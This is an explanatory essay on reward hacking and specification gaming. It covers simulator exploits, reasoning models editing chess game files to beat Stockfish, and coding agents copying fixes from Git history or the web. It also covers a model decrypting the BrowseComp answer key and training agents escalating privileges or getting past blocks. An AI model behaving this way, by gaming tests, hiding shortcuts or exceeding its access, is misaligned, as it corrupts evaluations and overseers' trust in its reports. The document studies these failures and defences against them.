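A rising score looks the same whether an agent is learning the task or exploiting a bug. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft agents that let the built-in player fight for them, recalled that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was on track until they looked at what the agents were doing. Baker and colleagues tracked how far objects moved in each game, but box surfing increased box movement only slightly. Feldt had a clearer warning because his results were too good for such a hard problem. He checked the evolutionary algorithm first, found nothing wrong with it, and only then suspected the simulator.

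Repairs have had mixed results. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed how the program calculated its time step, which made the movement more realistic.

William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. They patched the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

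Fixing one exploit can make another possible. In hide-and-seek, the researchers stopped the hiders from running away by adding walls around the play area, as well as the penalty for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through a corner of those walls.

A patch removes only one difference between T and T₀, so the next-best behaviour may exploit another. The researchers did not have to patch box surfing, however, because the hiders countered it by locking the boxes. This defence was only partly effective, and the hiders' average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

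### Simulators in 2026

Physics engines still make errors in simulating contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports contact artefacts in tests of robot-control policies in the simulator SAPIEN, whose default settings generate contacts between shapes up to 20 millimetres apart. In one set of tests, turning off one feature of the contact calculation still left artefacts in three episodes, while a more thoroughly repaired engine produced none.

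Searches still exploit simulator bugs that then have to be patched, and language models now help with both the searching and the patching. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for better solar-panel shapes, guided by a language model. The first runs scored extremely well with designs whose upper tiers floated in mid-air. Others exploited the way the optics simulator calculates in discrete pieces. A coding agent called Antigravity, working with a human expert, checked the results for physical violations and patched the scoring function or the simulator, and then the search ran again.

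Unlike Sims's creatures, a language model has a source of knowledge about physics besides the simulator, since it has presumably read that unsupported objects fall. The floating tiers suggest that this knowledge does not help much if the score depends only on the simulator. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns of a related problem: coding agents that write robot controllers typically treat the simulator as a complete and authoritative description of the task, so they may rely on internal variables or contact behaviour that a physical robot does not have.

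Some simulators are now neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what happens next. They can make errors in any situation the recordings don't cover. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom, where it had to avoid fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and could even make fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

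*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026) shows that control policies that do well in a simulator can still fail badly in actual physics. The study rebuilt a learned simulator for a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded moments of walking. The rebuilt versions predicted held-out recordings accurately, but the recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes. In actual physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

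Training had pushed these policies into situations where the simulator was wrong in their favour. The states and commands they encountered in the simulator lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original project's policy. A simulator rebuilt from the same data with five prediction heads instead of one erred in the opposite direction, predicting a fall in every episode by about step 17. One policy trained in it fell every time in physics, and another avoided falling by standing still.

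## Chess agents that changed the board instead of playing

Most of the agents that exploited simulator bugs found them by blind search, but a language model can find an exploit by reasoning. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, looked for this in its 2025 study *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. A reasoning model is a language model trained, partly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, the researchers expected such models to be more likely than earlier ones to bypass obstacles to a goal, even when people would prefer they didn't.

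### An opponent the models could not beat

Each model played Black against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* quotes the instruction as "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models entered their moves through a shell, a command line that also gave them access to the files storing the game.

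In the first runs that Palisade made public, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, tampered with the game five times out of five. The full study found a much lower rate. Schneier's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) gives figures from the original version, which covered trials between 10 January and 13 February 2025. The researchers revised the study that August, and Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports the new figures. The table uses the revised figures for the OpenAI reasoning models and the original one for DeepSeek R1. The last two rows come from Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*

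| Model | Runs with an attempt to get around normal play |
|---|---|
| o3 | 88% |
| o1-preview | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% |
| o1 and o3-mini | none |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost none |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a hint | more than two thirds |

The hint described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". Attempts to tamper often failed. In the original version, o1-preview won by tampering in 6 percent of its games, and R1 never won that way. The later model o3 won games only by tampering.

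In some runs, the models started a second copy of Stockfish and used it to get moves. In others, they replaced the opponent's program or rewrote the record of where the pieces stood. Stockfish would resign once it evaluated its position as the equivalent of five pawns behind, so a doctored position could end the game immediately. Klein, a chess master, noticed that one position quoted in the study is a draw, because White's king can capture Black's queen.

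These are breakouts, since no rule of chess lets a player rearrange the pieces or replace the opponent.

The percentages are approximate. The o1-preview figure comes from 123 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. According to Ward, the judges who classified the runs also disagreed about up to a quarter of them. The zeros are even harder to interpret. Runs with o1 and o3-mini had an unusually high rate of technical failures, so those models may have declined to tamper or may never have got far enough to try. The Decoder reports that some weaker models could not form a coherent chess strategy.

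The comparison between models only partly supports Palisade's expectation. The reasoning models o3 and o1-preview tampered most often without a hint. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tampered under the default prompt, even though Palisade had switched off its reasoning mode. Ward suggests that its training may have left a tendency that remained when the mode was off.

### Whether the models were cheating

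The study's critics mostly accepted that the models had done these things but disputed what to call them. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who said it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to say a model cheats when it solves its task with the moves available to it. Rewriting the board was one of those moves. Klein quotes David Joerg of Chess.com, who similarly said that if people ask an AI to get from one place to another and don't ban jetpacks, they shouldn't be surprised if it builds one.

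Editing a game file is sometimes normal. A programmer might give Stockfish a hopeless position to check that it resigns at the right moment. The models had a shell, instructions that encouraged them to explore, and an order to beat an opponent they could not beat at chess. A model could reasonably conclude that the task was a computer puzzle rather than a game of chess.

One of the researchers replied that nearly all chess games follow well-known rules, that the models know this, and that most of them didn't tamper with the board under the default prompt. The last point is stronger than the appeal to the rules, which doesn't settle whether the task is a game of chess or a puzzle that contains one. If the instructions had plainly invited tampering, more of the capable models should have tampered. The researchers also tried prompts that didn't encourage the models to look around. They responded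 to the objection that most people would also cheat if they could by saying that they would like AI systems to be trustworthy.

The models' written reasoning doesn't resolve the dispute. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It evidently distinguished winning from winning fairly, but the remark also reads as an honest attempt to work out what the instruction permitted.

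The tampering was a breakout whether or not it was cheating, but the dispute matters for predicting what a model will do elsewhere. A model that misread an unclear task may behave well once the task is clear, but one that knowingly ignored the limits may not. Palisade Research itself has since written that behavioural studies mostly produce "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way but reveal less about when and why.

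### Newer models and fairer games

Later experiments changed the parts of the design that critics had questioned. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents games they could win. The agents played 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 Go positions, all favourable to them, and could restart each game up to six times. The prompt described the event as a tournament to evaluate the agent's playing ability. It did not explicitly forbid outside help, and a configuration file showed where to find an engine that could rank moves. The agents had no shell, but they could read and edit files and send requests to other programs.

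Phan and colleagues counted any attempt to get an engine's help or to edit the game or opponent files. Across both games, the rate was 100 percent for Grok 4.7, 93 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 2 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made no attempts. Agents therefore don't need to face an unbeatable opponent to behave this way. These rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's because they count asking an engine for help as well as changing the board.

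In September 2026, Dean Valentine designed a separate test in which an agent again faces an unbeatable opponent, Stockfish, on a machine where another chess engine is available. The agent is told in the prompt that the test measures its ability to beat the best current chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues repeated the test with 20 games per model and found that GPT-6 Astra sent requests to the other engine in 90 percent of its games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. When they replaced one sentence so that the prompt referred to chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15 percent for GPT-6 Astra and zero for Claude Fable 5.1.

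Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found that Astra used the engine in all 20 games under the original wording. It won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. When Hoang added a short definition of "your own ability" as what the agent can work out for itself, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. Replacing "your ability" with "own reasoning" had nearly the same effect, and Astra used the engine in one of ten games.

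Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule, which seems right. Astra's failure to mention the engine is still some evidence that it did, since an agent that thought the engine was allowed had no obvious reason to leave it out. Brendan Long, a reader of Hoang's post, pointed out that in ordinary use nobody can try dozens of phrasings to find the one that works. Clearer wording also does not help with every model. In the *CheatBench* chess games, Gemini 3.8 Flash still sought help or tampered 87 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Don't cheat!"

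An agent can also stop choosing its own moves without tampering with anything. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which measures how agents improve with experience, GPT-5.6 Sol could write programs and save them for later games. At first it chose each move itself, and lost a pawn and then a knight to a weakened version of Stockfish. Later it let a chess engine it had written choose every move, and won by checkmate. The agent was supposed to build tools, so this was not a breakout. A StarCraft tournament in October 2026 produced a more disputed case, in which GPT-6 Astra reportedly downloaded and ran a leading bot written by people (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft*, 2026).

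### Why Stockfish never leaves the board

Stockfish plays far better chess than any of the language models Palisade tested, and it ran on the same kind of computer. Dedicated chess machines surpassed the best human players long ago, as Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* notes, but none of them wins by editing a file.

The explanation lies in what an engine searches. It stores a position s, which records where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and a few details such as whether castling is still allowed. A(s) is the list of legal moves in that position. Writing s·a for the position after move a, the value of s to the player about to move is

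V(s) = max over a in A(s) of −V(s·a)

The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A position is worth −1 to a player who has been checkmated, and a draw is worth 0. Working backwards from the end of the game, one could in principle use this formula to find the value of every position, but there are too many lines of play, about 119 million after only three moves by each side. An engine therefore stops at some depth, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and skips branches that can't change its choice.

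No move in A(s) edits a file, distracts an opponent or cuts off the power. A faster computer would let the engine search further ahead, but every position it reached would still be a chess position. Running the engine does affect the full state of the machine, x, by filling memory and warming the processor. But the engine compares moves only by V, which depends on s alone, so it never picks a move for its effect on anything other than s.

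A chess engine's training doesn't normally give it a reason to act outside the game. The engine can learn to estimate values from a vast number of positions and results, all within the formal game. Suppose that developers instead kept whichever version won the most matches on real machines, without checking how it won. Selection would then also depend on effects outside the game, and a version that happened to crash its opponents could survive, as the five-in-a-row program from Texas did.

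A language model with a shell can choose from a much larger set of actions than Stockfish can, including commands that change files. It therefore has far more ways to win, even if it plays chess poorly.

### Rich domains

Writers on AI safety have a general term for this difference. They call a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

1. The space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for us to search it for all the best ones.
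2. The known rules don't let us easily prove that some event can't happen or that some goal is out of reach.

The concept has a rough spectrum, from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. "Logical" here means the game as a mathematical object, with no physical board or players.

Logical tic-tac-toe fails the first condition because a computer can check every order of filling the nine squares, of which there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880. Logical chess is too large for that, so we can't list every good strategy, but its rules still set some firm limits. For example, no legal sequence of moves gives White a second king.

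Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go, though Go is vastly more complicated, because a physical board has surroundings that the rules of the game don't describe. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) provides a small example, in which o3-mini played tic-tac-toe in an environment where it could alter the game's state, under prompts that asked it to be creative or even evil. In some responses it proposed to rewrite the board so that it already had two in a row, and then complete the line. Models also proposed changing the code so that a full board counted as a win.

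Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page from a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, argues that nearly every real problem is like this because most things are connected with many others. It lists ways to win a real game of chess: choosing moves likely to fool the particular opponent, annoying or drugging them, bribing them with candy, switching pieces while nobody is looking, or paying off the referees. The most elaborate suggestion begins by forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio, much as the evolved oscillator did by accident.

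### What richness does and does not imply

The two conditions describe what people can search and prove. A domain can be rich even if no agent in it ever does anything unexpected. So the thesis implies that we can't rule out unintended strategies, not that an agent will find them.

An agent in a rich domain will use an unintended strategy only if it can reach that strategy, finds it and prefers it to normal play. Stockfish runs on a computer that is part of such a domain, but it only plays chess. The models in Palisade's study could reach the game files, but o1-preview still left the board alone in roughly two thirds of its runs.

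The page's draft notes contain a similar qualification. Throwing a pebble on Earth slightly changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, but according to the notes this isn't a means of doing anything, because an agent couldn't isolate an effect it could control. A connection between things therefore counts as a means only if an agent can use it.

Arbital also says we should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that we can't foresee all the strategies it might use. This applies to every superintelligence with more complicated options than an imagined machine that reports only whether a statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The page doesn't derive the one-third figure, which is meant to make words like "almost all" more definite. Palisade's percentages can't test the figure because they measure a different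 quantity in much weaker systems.

The thesis is more useful as a rule about the burden of proof. Anyone who relies on an agent having only a few options needs evidence that it has no others, and the chess studies show that agents well short of superintelligence do use strategies of the kind on Arbital's list. Narrowing the domain can sometimes provide that evidence. If Palisade's models had only been able to send moves to a separate machine that rejected illegal ones, they could not have rewritten the board through a shell. But this would work only if the program checking the moves correctly rejected illegal ones.

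### A proof checker that missed a gap

Formal mathematics should be one of the safest places to depend on a program that checks the work. In the language Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof as a series of steps, and a computer checks each one. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American university competition. A version about a hundredth of the size solved 13 that the large one had not. The paper presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used particular theorems about the sizes of sets.

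Some of the small model's success also came from invalid proofs. Lean has a command that searches its library for a theorem that might help with the current step. People use it while drafting, but leaving it in a finished proof is the same as leaving the step blank. *LeanTree* (2025) identified two of DeepSeek's Putnam proofs that were invalid because they contained the command. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces the failure to a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 and counts at least three affected proofs, one of them from another problem set.

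*LeanTree* suggests that the small model may have beaten the large one on certain problems because it had learned to exploit the bug. This is plausible, because training that rewards accepted proofs will reinforce a blank step if the checker accepts it. But the invalid proofs identified so far include only two from PutnamBench, so they don't account for all 13 extra solutions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* predicts that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The large model seems to be a counterexample, since it apparently did not learn to exploit the bug.

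Under Lean's rules, an incomplete proof proves nothing, but the program that enforced those rules accepted the model's incomplete proof. The same problem applies even to Arbital's imagined set-theory machine, whose options are narrow only if its proof checker has no exploitable bugs.

Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker called comparator, which permits only a conservative set of axioms and disallows some riskier proof methods. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that comparator does not address every such problem, because the bug lay deeper than the proof commands comparator restricts. The paper therefore also recommends using a repaired version of Lean, inspecting the axioms each proof relies on, and applying the strictest available checks during training, when a model can still learn to depend on a loophole.

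## Coding and browsing agents that looked up the answers

DeepSeek's small prover got past a checker that had a bug. An agent can also pass a test whose checker works perfectly if it can look up the answer. Coding tests are especially vulnerable to this because many of them reuse old bugs whose fixes are already public.

### A fix left in the project's history

SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, gives an agent a description of a bug and the code of a real open-source project from before the bug was fixed. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the version with the real fix.

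The projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores a snapshot of all the files, called a commit, each time a developer records a change. Suppose the fix arrived in the 51st commit, c₅₁. To build the task, someone downloads the project and sets it back to c₅₀. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this can leave the answer behind, because going back to an older commit changes the visible files but doesn't delete the later commits. Even deleting the named branches that lead to those commits leaves them in storage until Git clears out unused data. In the notation used earlier, the designers pictured s, the project at c₅₀, while the full state of the machine, x, also contained c₅₁.

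In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a run in which the model Composer 2.5 found the commit with the fix in the stored Git history and displayed its changes. The model then had Git apply those changes to the working files, without needing to find out what had caused the bug.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future commits from its environments, but the same leak turned up in a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the stored solution in more than 12 percent of the runs it reviewed, while most other models had not read it.

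### Contaminated solutions and gamed graders

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its old transcripts for cheating and had people check the successful cases. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman sort the results into two categories. In *solution contamination*, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

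| Test | What the agents did | Category | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found flags or published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

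The percentages are lower bounds, and the counts are small. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved three challenges by finding answers online and o3 solved one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code in two of its 498 runs. In one, it wrote that it was downloading the changes for "a lesson". Claude Opus 4 sometimes came across future commits in the history, but CAISI found no case in which it read the fix for the bug it was working on.

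Many more attempts failed. For example, some agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

CAISI's categories describe how a measurement goes wrong, so they don't correspond exactly to breakouts. In one case of grader gaming, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but disabled the check instead. It was allowed to edit the code, so this was specification gaming by ordinary means, like the boat race. Downloading the fix through a connection meant for installing software packages is closer to a breakout.

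### Cursor's audit

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, found much higher rates in June 2026. It built an agent to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor read the task and the full transcript, then judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. It was not shown whether the run had passed, so that could not influence its judgment.

According to Jain, the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. In 57 percent of all 731 runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it extracted the fix from the Git history.

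Some agents worked out from their surroundings that an answer must exist. One had to repair a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, and first tried to reproduce it with the copy of jq installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Another agent found a web page that displayed the hidden tests and the correct fix.

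Cursor then reran the tests with these sources closed. Its stricter harness replaced each project's history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to an approved list of sites that supply software packages.

| Test | Model | Usual access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
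| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, and it lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, so the audit was hardly an advertisement for it.

Opus 4.8 often seems to have looked up answers it didn't need. If 87.1 percent of the audited runs passed and 63 percent of those retrieved the fix, then about 55 percent of all runs passed with a retrieved fix. Closing access lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved around three quarters of those tasks without the fix.

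Automated auditors make mistakes, but other evidence suggests that this one was not wildly wrong. The fall in scores doesn't depend on its judgement. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also found similar behaviour on SWE-bench Multilingual, using a panel of three language models as the judge. When agents had internet access and no special instructions, the panel found attempted shortcuts in 61 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model tested. Human reviewers agreed with the panel about these attempts 95 percent of the time.

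CAISI's low rates are harder to explain, since its agents also had internet access. Its models were older, and Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models do this far more often. Opus 4.6's scores fell by less than a point on both tests, which supports that conclusion. But GPT models lost only about 1 to 4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, so being newer or more capable can't be the whole explanation. Prompts also matter. Jain notes that attempts increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

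### An answer key on the web

Agents that search the web can find the test they are taking. CAISI's *Background* reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up the answers to test questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of these tests, performance fell by about 15 percent.

In those cases the agents could read the answers directly, but a case that Anthropic described in March 2026 took more work. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of whether agents can find obscure facts online. Nobody had told it which test this was. After some ordinary searches, it began to suspect that the question came from a test and tried to find out which one.

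The Decoder reports that the model went through a list of known tests. It ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, then sent helper agents to search for BrowseComp. BrowseComp's answers were encrypted, but the program that decrypts them was public and contained the key. The model wrote its own version of that program. Its web tool couldn't handle the format of the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

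According to Rogero, Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer key, in independent runs. The two successes were therefore not a one-time accident, though both numbers are small for a test of this size.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that better cheating detection flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

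This is a breakout even though every tool worked as intended. BrowseComp's designers wanted agents to search the web, and a person who knew the rules would have expected a lot of searching, but not that an agent would identify the test and decrypt its answer key.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

In some newer tests, agents write an entire program instead of fixing a bug. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation organisation METR, agents must recreate an existing program without access to its source code. The new program has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees.

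METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. Rogero writes that the model tried various elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. The figure counts attempted hacks, whether or not they succeeded.

The agent was trying to get information out of the evaluator, which went further than copying a fix that came with the project. METR saw something similar in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Such cheating makes it harder to estimate how long a task an AI system can complete.

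Epoch AI describes the released version of MirrorCode as cheat-resistant. Agents work in a sandbox with no internet and no copy of the original code, and the hidden tests prevent them from storing the expected outputs in a table. Even with these restrictions, Opus 4.7 recreated nearly all of a program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks.

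However, a sandbox can't remove what a model remembers. The programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that memory had some effect, but doubts that it explains most of the results, because models recreated some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised.

### Closing one route after another

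Qwen (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, ran into the problem while training the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The training tasks came from real projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The team knew such tasks could leak future commits, so it removed the branches and tags that led to them, along with each project's link to GitHub.

Later in training, agents began to reconnect the projects to GitHub or download the history again by other means. The team kept internet access available because agents need it to read documentation and install packages, but it blocked any command that contained both a link to a project's online repository and a word associated with network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After improving this rule, the team inspected transcripts by hand and found that the behaviour had effectively stopped.

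Rogero describes these agents as working around a block on certain GitHub actions. According to Qwen, they worked around the earlier removal of links and history, and the block came later and worked. But a rule that looks for particular words and links covers only the routes its designers thought of. It might not have stopped the agent in Cursor's audit that found the answer on a different web page.

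The Qwen case also helps explain the habit, since training reinforces cheating that succeeds. Gui argues that models learned such shortcuts in leaky training environments and still try them where they no longer work.

To test whether the behaviour persists, Gui ran nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. He had removed all future commits and blocked the internet. Eight of the nine models still looked for the answer on at least some tasks. They typically tried to solve the problem first, then searched the project's history for later work, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. One DeepSeek model reasoned, "It's a benchmark setup, often they clone the repo at base commit", and looked for leftovers.

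The searches clustered on harder tasks. No model searched when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or to add one missing label to an image format.

Gui's count probably includes some honest work. For example, he puts listing the machine's installed software in the most serious category, although he accepts that it was a normal step on one task. His explanation is also hard to prove because he tested finished models and did not train any. A model that had never seen a leaky environment might still reason its way to the same search, as Opus 4.6 seems to have done with BrowseComp.

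The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, did nothing suspicious in any of its runs. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's audit of the same model makes that hard to accept. Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan, and his harness and tasks differed from Cursor's, so a more cautious conclusion is that Opus 4.8's behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

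### When a lookup is a breakout

People who use coding agents want them to read documentation, search the web and study a project's history. A programmer whose software crashes because of a bug that somebody fixed last month would want the agent to find that fix, but an agent that did the same on SWE-bench would make its test result invalid.

CAISI considers a lookup out of bounds when it uses information that would not exist in the situation the test represents. SWE-bench is meant to measure how well an agent would fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, when there would be no future commit to read. The criterion applies whether or not the agent knew this or broke a written rule. CAISI holds that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, and treats a model's willingness to go against its instructions as a separate question.

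The other answer is that a lookup becomes a breakout only when the agent ignores an instruction or gets around a barrier, as Qwen's agents did when they restored a link that the team had removed. On this view, if the builders gave an agent a network connection and a full history and said nothing about how to use them, using them is part of the job. Critics of the chess study made much the same argument about the board.

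Researchers who apply these ideas to transcripts draw the line in different places.

| Behaviour | Gui | Ludwig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading history up to the starting commit | Honest | Allowed |
| Listing the whole history and happening on later commits | Honest | Shortcut if the aim is to find later commits |
| Writing the fix from memory of the published code | Honest | Shortcut |
| Downloading the project's current code | Cheating | Shortcut |
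| Searching the disk for a newer copy | Cheating | Shortcut |

Gui disagrees with Ludwig and colleagues most clearly about whether an agent may use a fix it remembers. Gui allows it because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. Ludwig and colleagues count it against the agent because it has still not solved the problem independently. Gui's answer fits breakouts better, since an agent that writes down what it remembers has used no channel its designers overlooked. But a remembered fix can spoil a measurement as badly as a downloaded one.

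CAISI's criterion is the better guide to whether a lookup lies outside the designed action set, because that set depends on what the builders meant the agent to do. It makes the answer depend on the task, which seems right. Fetching a published fix is a designed action for an agent helping the programmer with the crashing software, but not for one taking SWE-bench. The permission criterion is more useful for judging the agent, because an agent that could not have known about a limit has not disregarded it.

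Builders can bring the two criteria together by stating the limit. Ludwig and colleagues told agents to construct the solution independently, without consulting the project's later code, future commits, memorised solutions or local caches. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the share of runs in which agents tried to look up the answer fell from 59–91 percent to 9–14 percent. With the instruction and internet access, the models scored within about two points of what they scored with neither. Much of the copying therefore seems to have happened because nobody had told the agents not to.

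The attempts that remained are harder to excuse, but the count of them is less reliable. With the instruction in place, human reviewers and the panel of models agreed only 77 to 89 percent of the time, so the panel's errors could account for much of a rate near 10 percent.

Telling agents not to cheat doesn't always stop them. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set agents a task like MirrorCode's and, in one experiment, gave them open internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 percent and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 percent, mostly for looking up the original source code. It flagged GPT-5 mini on 1 percent. For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks. Yang and colleagues decided they could rely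 on neither the ban nor the judges, and kept the internet off for the main test.

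## Agents that probed their training machines

When an agent looks up an answer during a test, the result becomes unreliable. During training, as with Qwen's agents, a successful lookup also changes the model. OpenAI, DeepSeek and a team linked to Alibaba have described agents that went further and explored the training machines.

### How training rewards a breakout

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, includes a common rule for deciding how strongly training reinforces an attempt. The model makes 16 attempts at the same task. In the simplest case, an attempt has a reward R of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and its *advantage* is

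A = R − (average R of the 16 attempts)

Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 8 of 16 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

Training therefore reinforces a success most strongly when only one attempt in 16 achieves it. The algorithm also applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote during the attempt. If an agent searches the machine for an hour and then finds a flaw, training reinforces the search as much as the exploit. The agent can search in every environment, even though the flaw may exist in only one.

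Training also involves far more runs than people can watch. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one unit of the platform running DeepSeek's agents serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to about 380,000 open at once. Some of these are for testing. If one sandbox in a million contained a successful breakout, there would be about three a day.

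### Two tasks from OpenAI's training runs

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion at Hugging Face, tracing some of the agents' behaviour back to training. In one training task, an agent had to post on a social media site running on a local machine and make the post's updated time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment widely and found that its browser had full administrative privileges. It used them to gain the same privileges for itself, then changed the time.

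This was a breakout, but hard to call specification gaming. The instruction asked for a post with a certain time, and the agent produced one. If the task's author had forgotten to provide a control, the agent achieved what the author wanted another way.

Another agent had to recreate a software library without direct access to the original. As in MirrorCode, it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. It used this to get direct access to the library and copied it exactly into its submission. Here the agent did game the specification, since the task was to write the library itself.

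Both agents received a positive reward. An evaluator that checks only the final result can't distinguish a copied library from an original one that behaves identically, or an administrator's change to a post from a permitted one.

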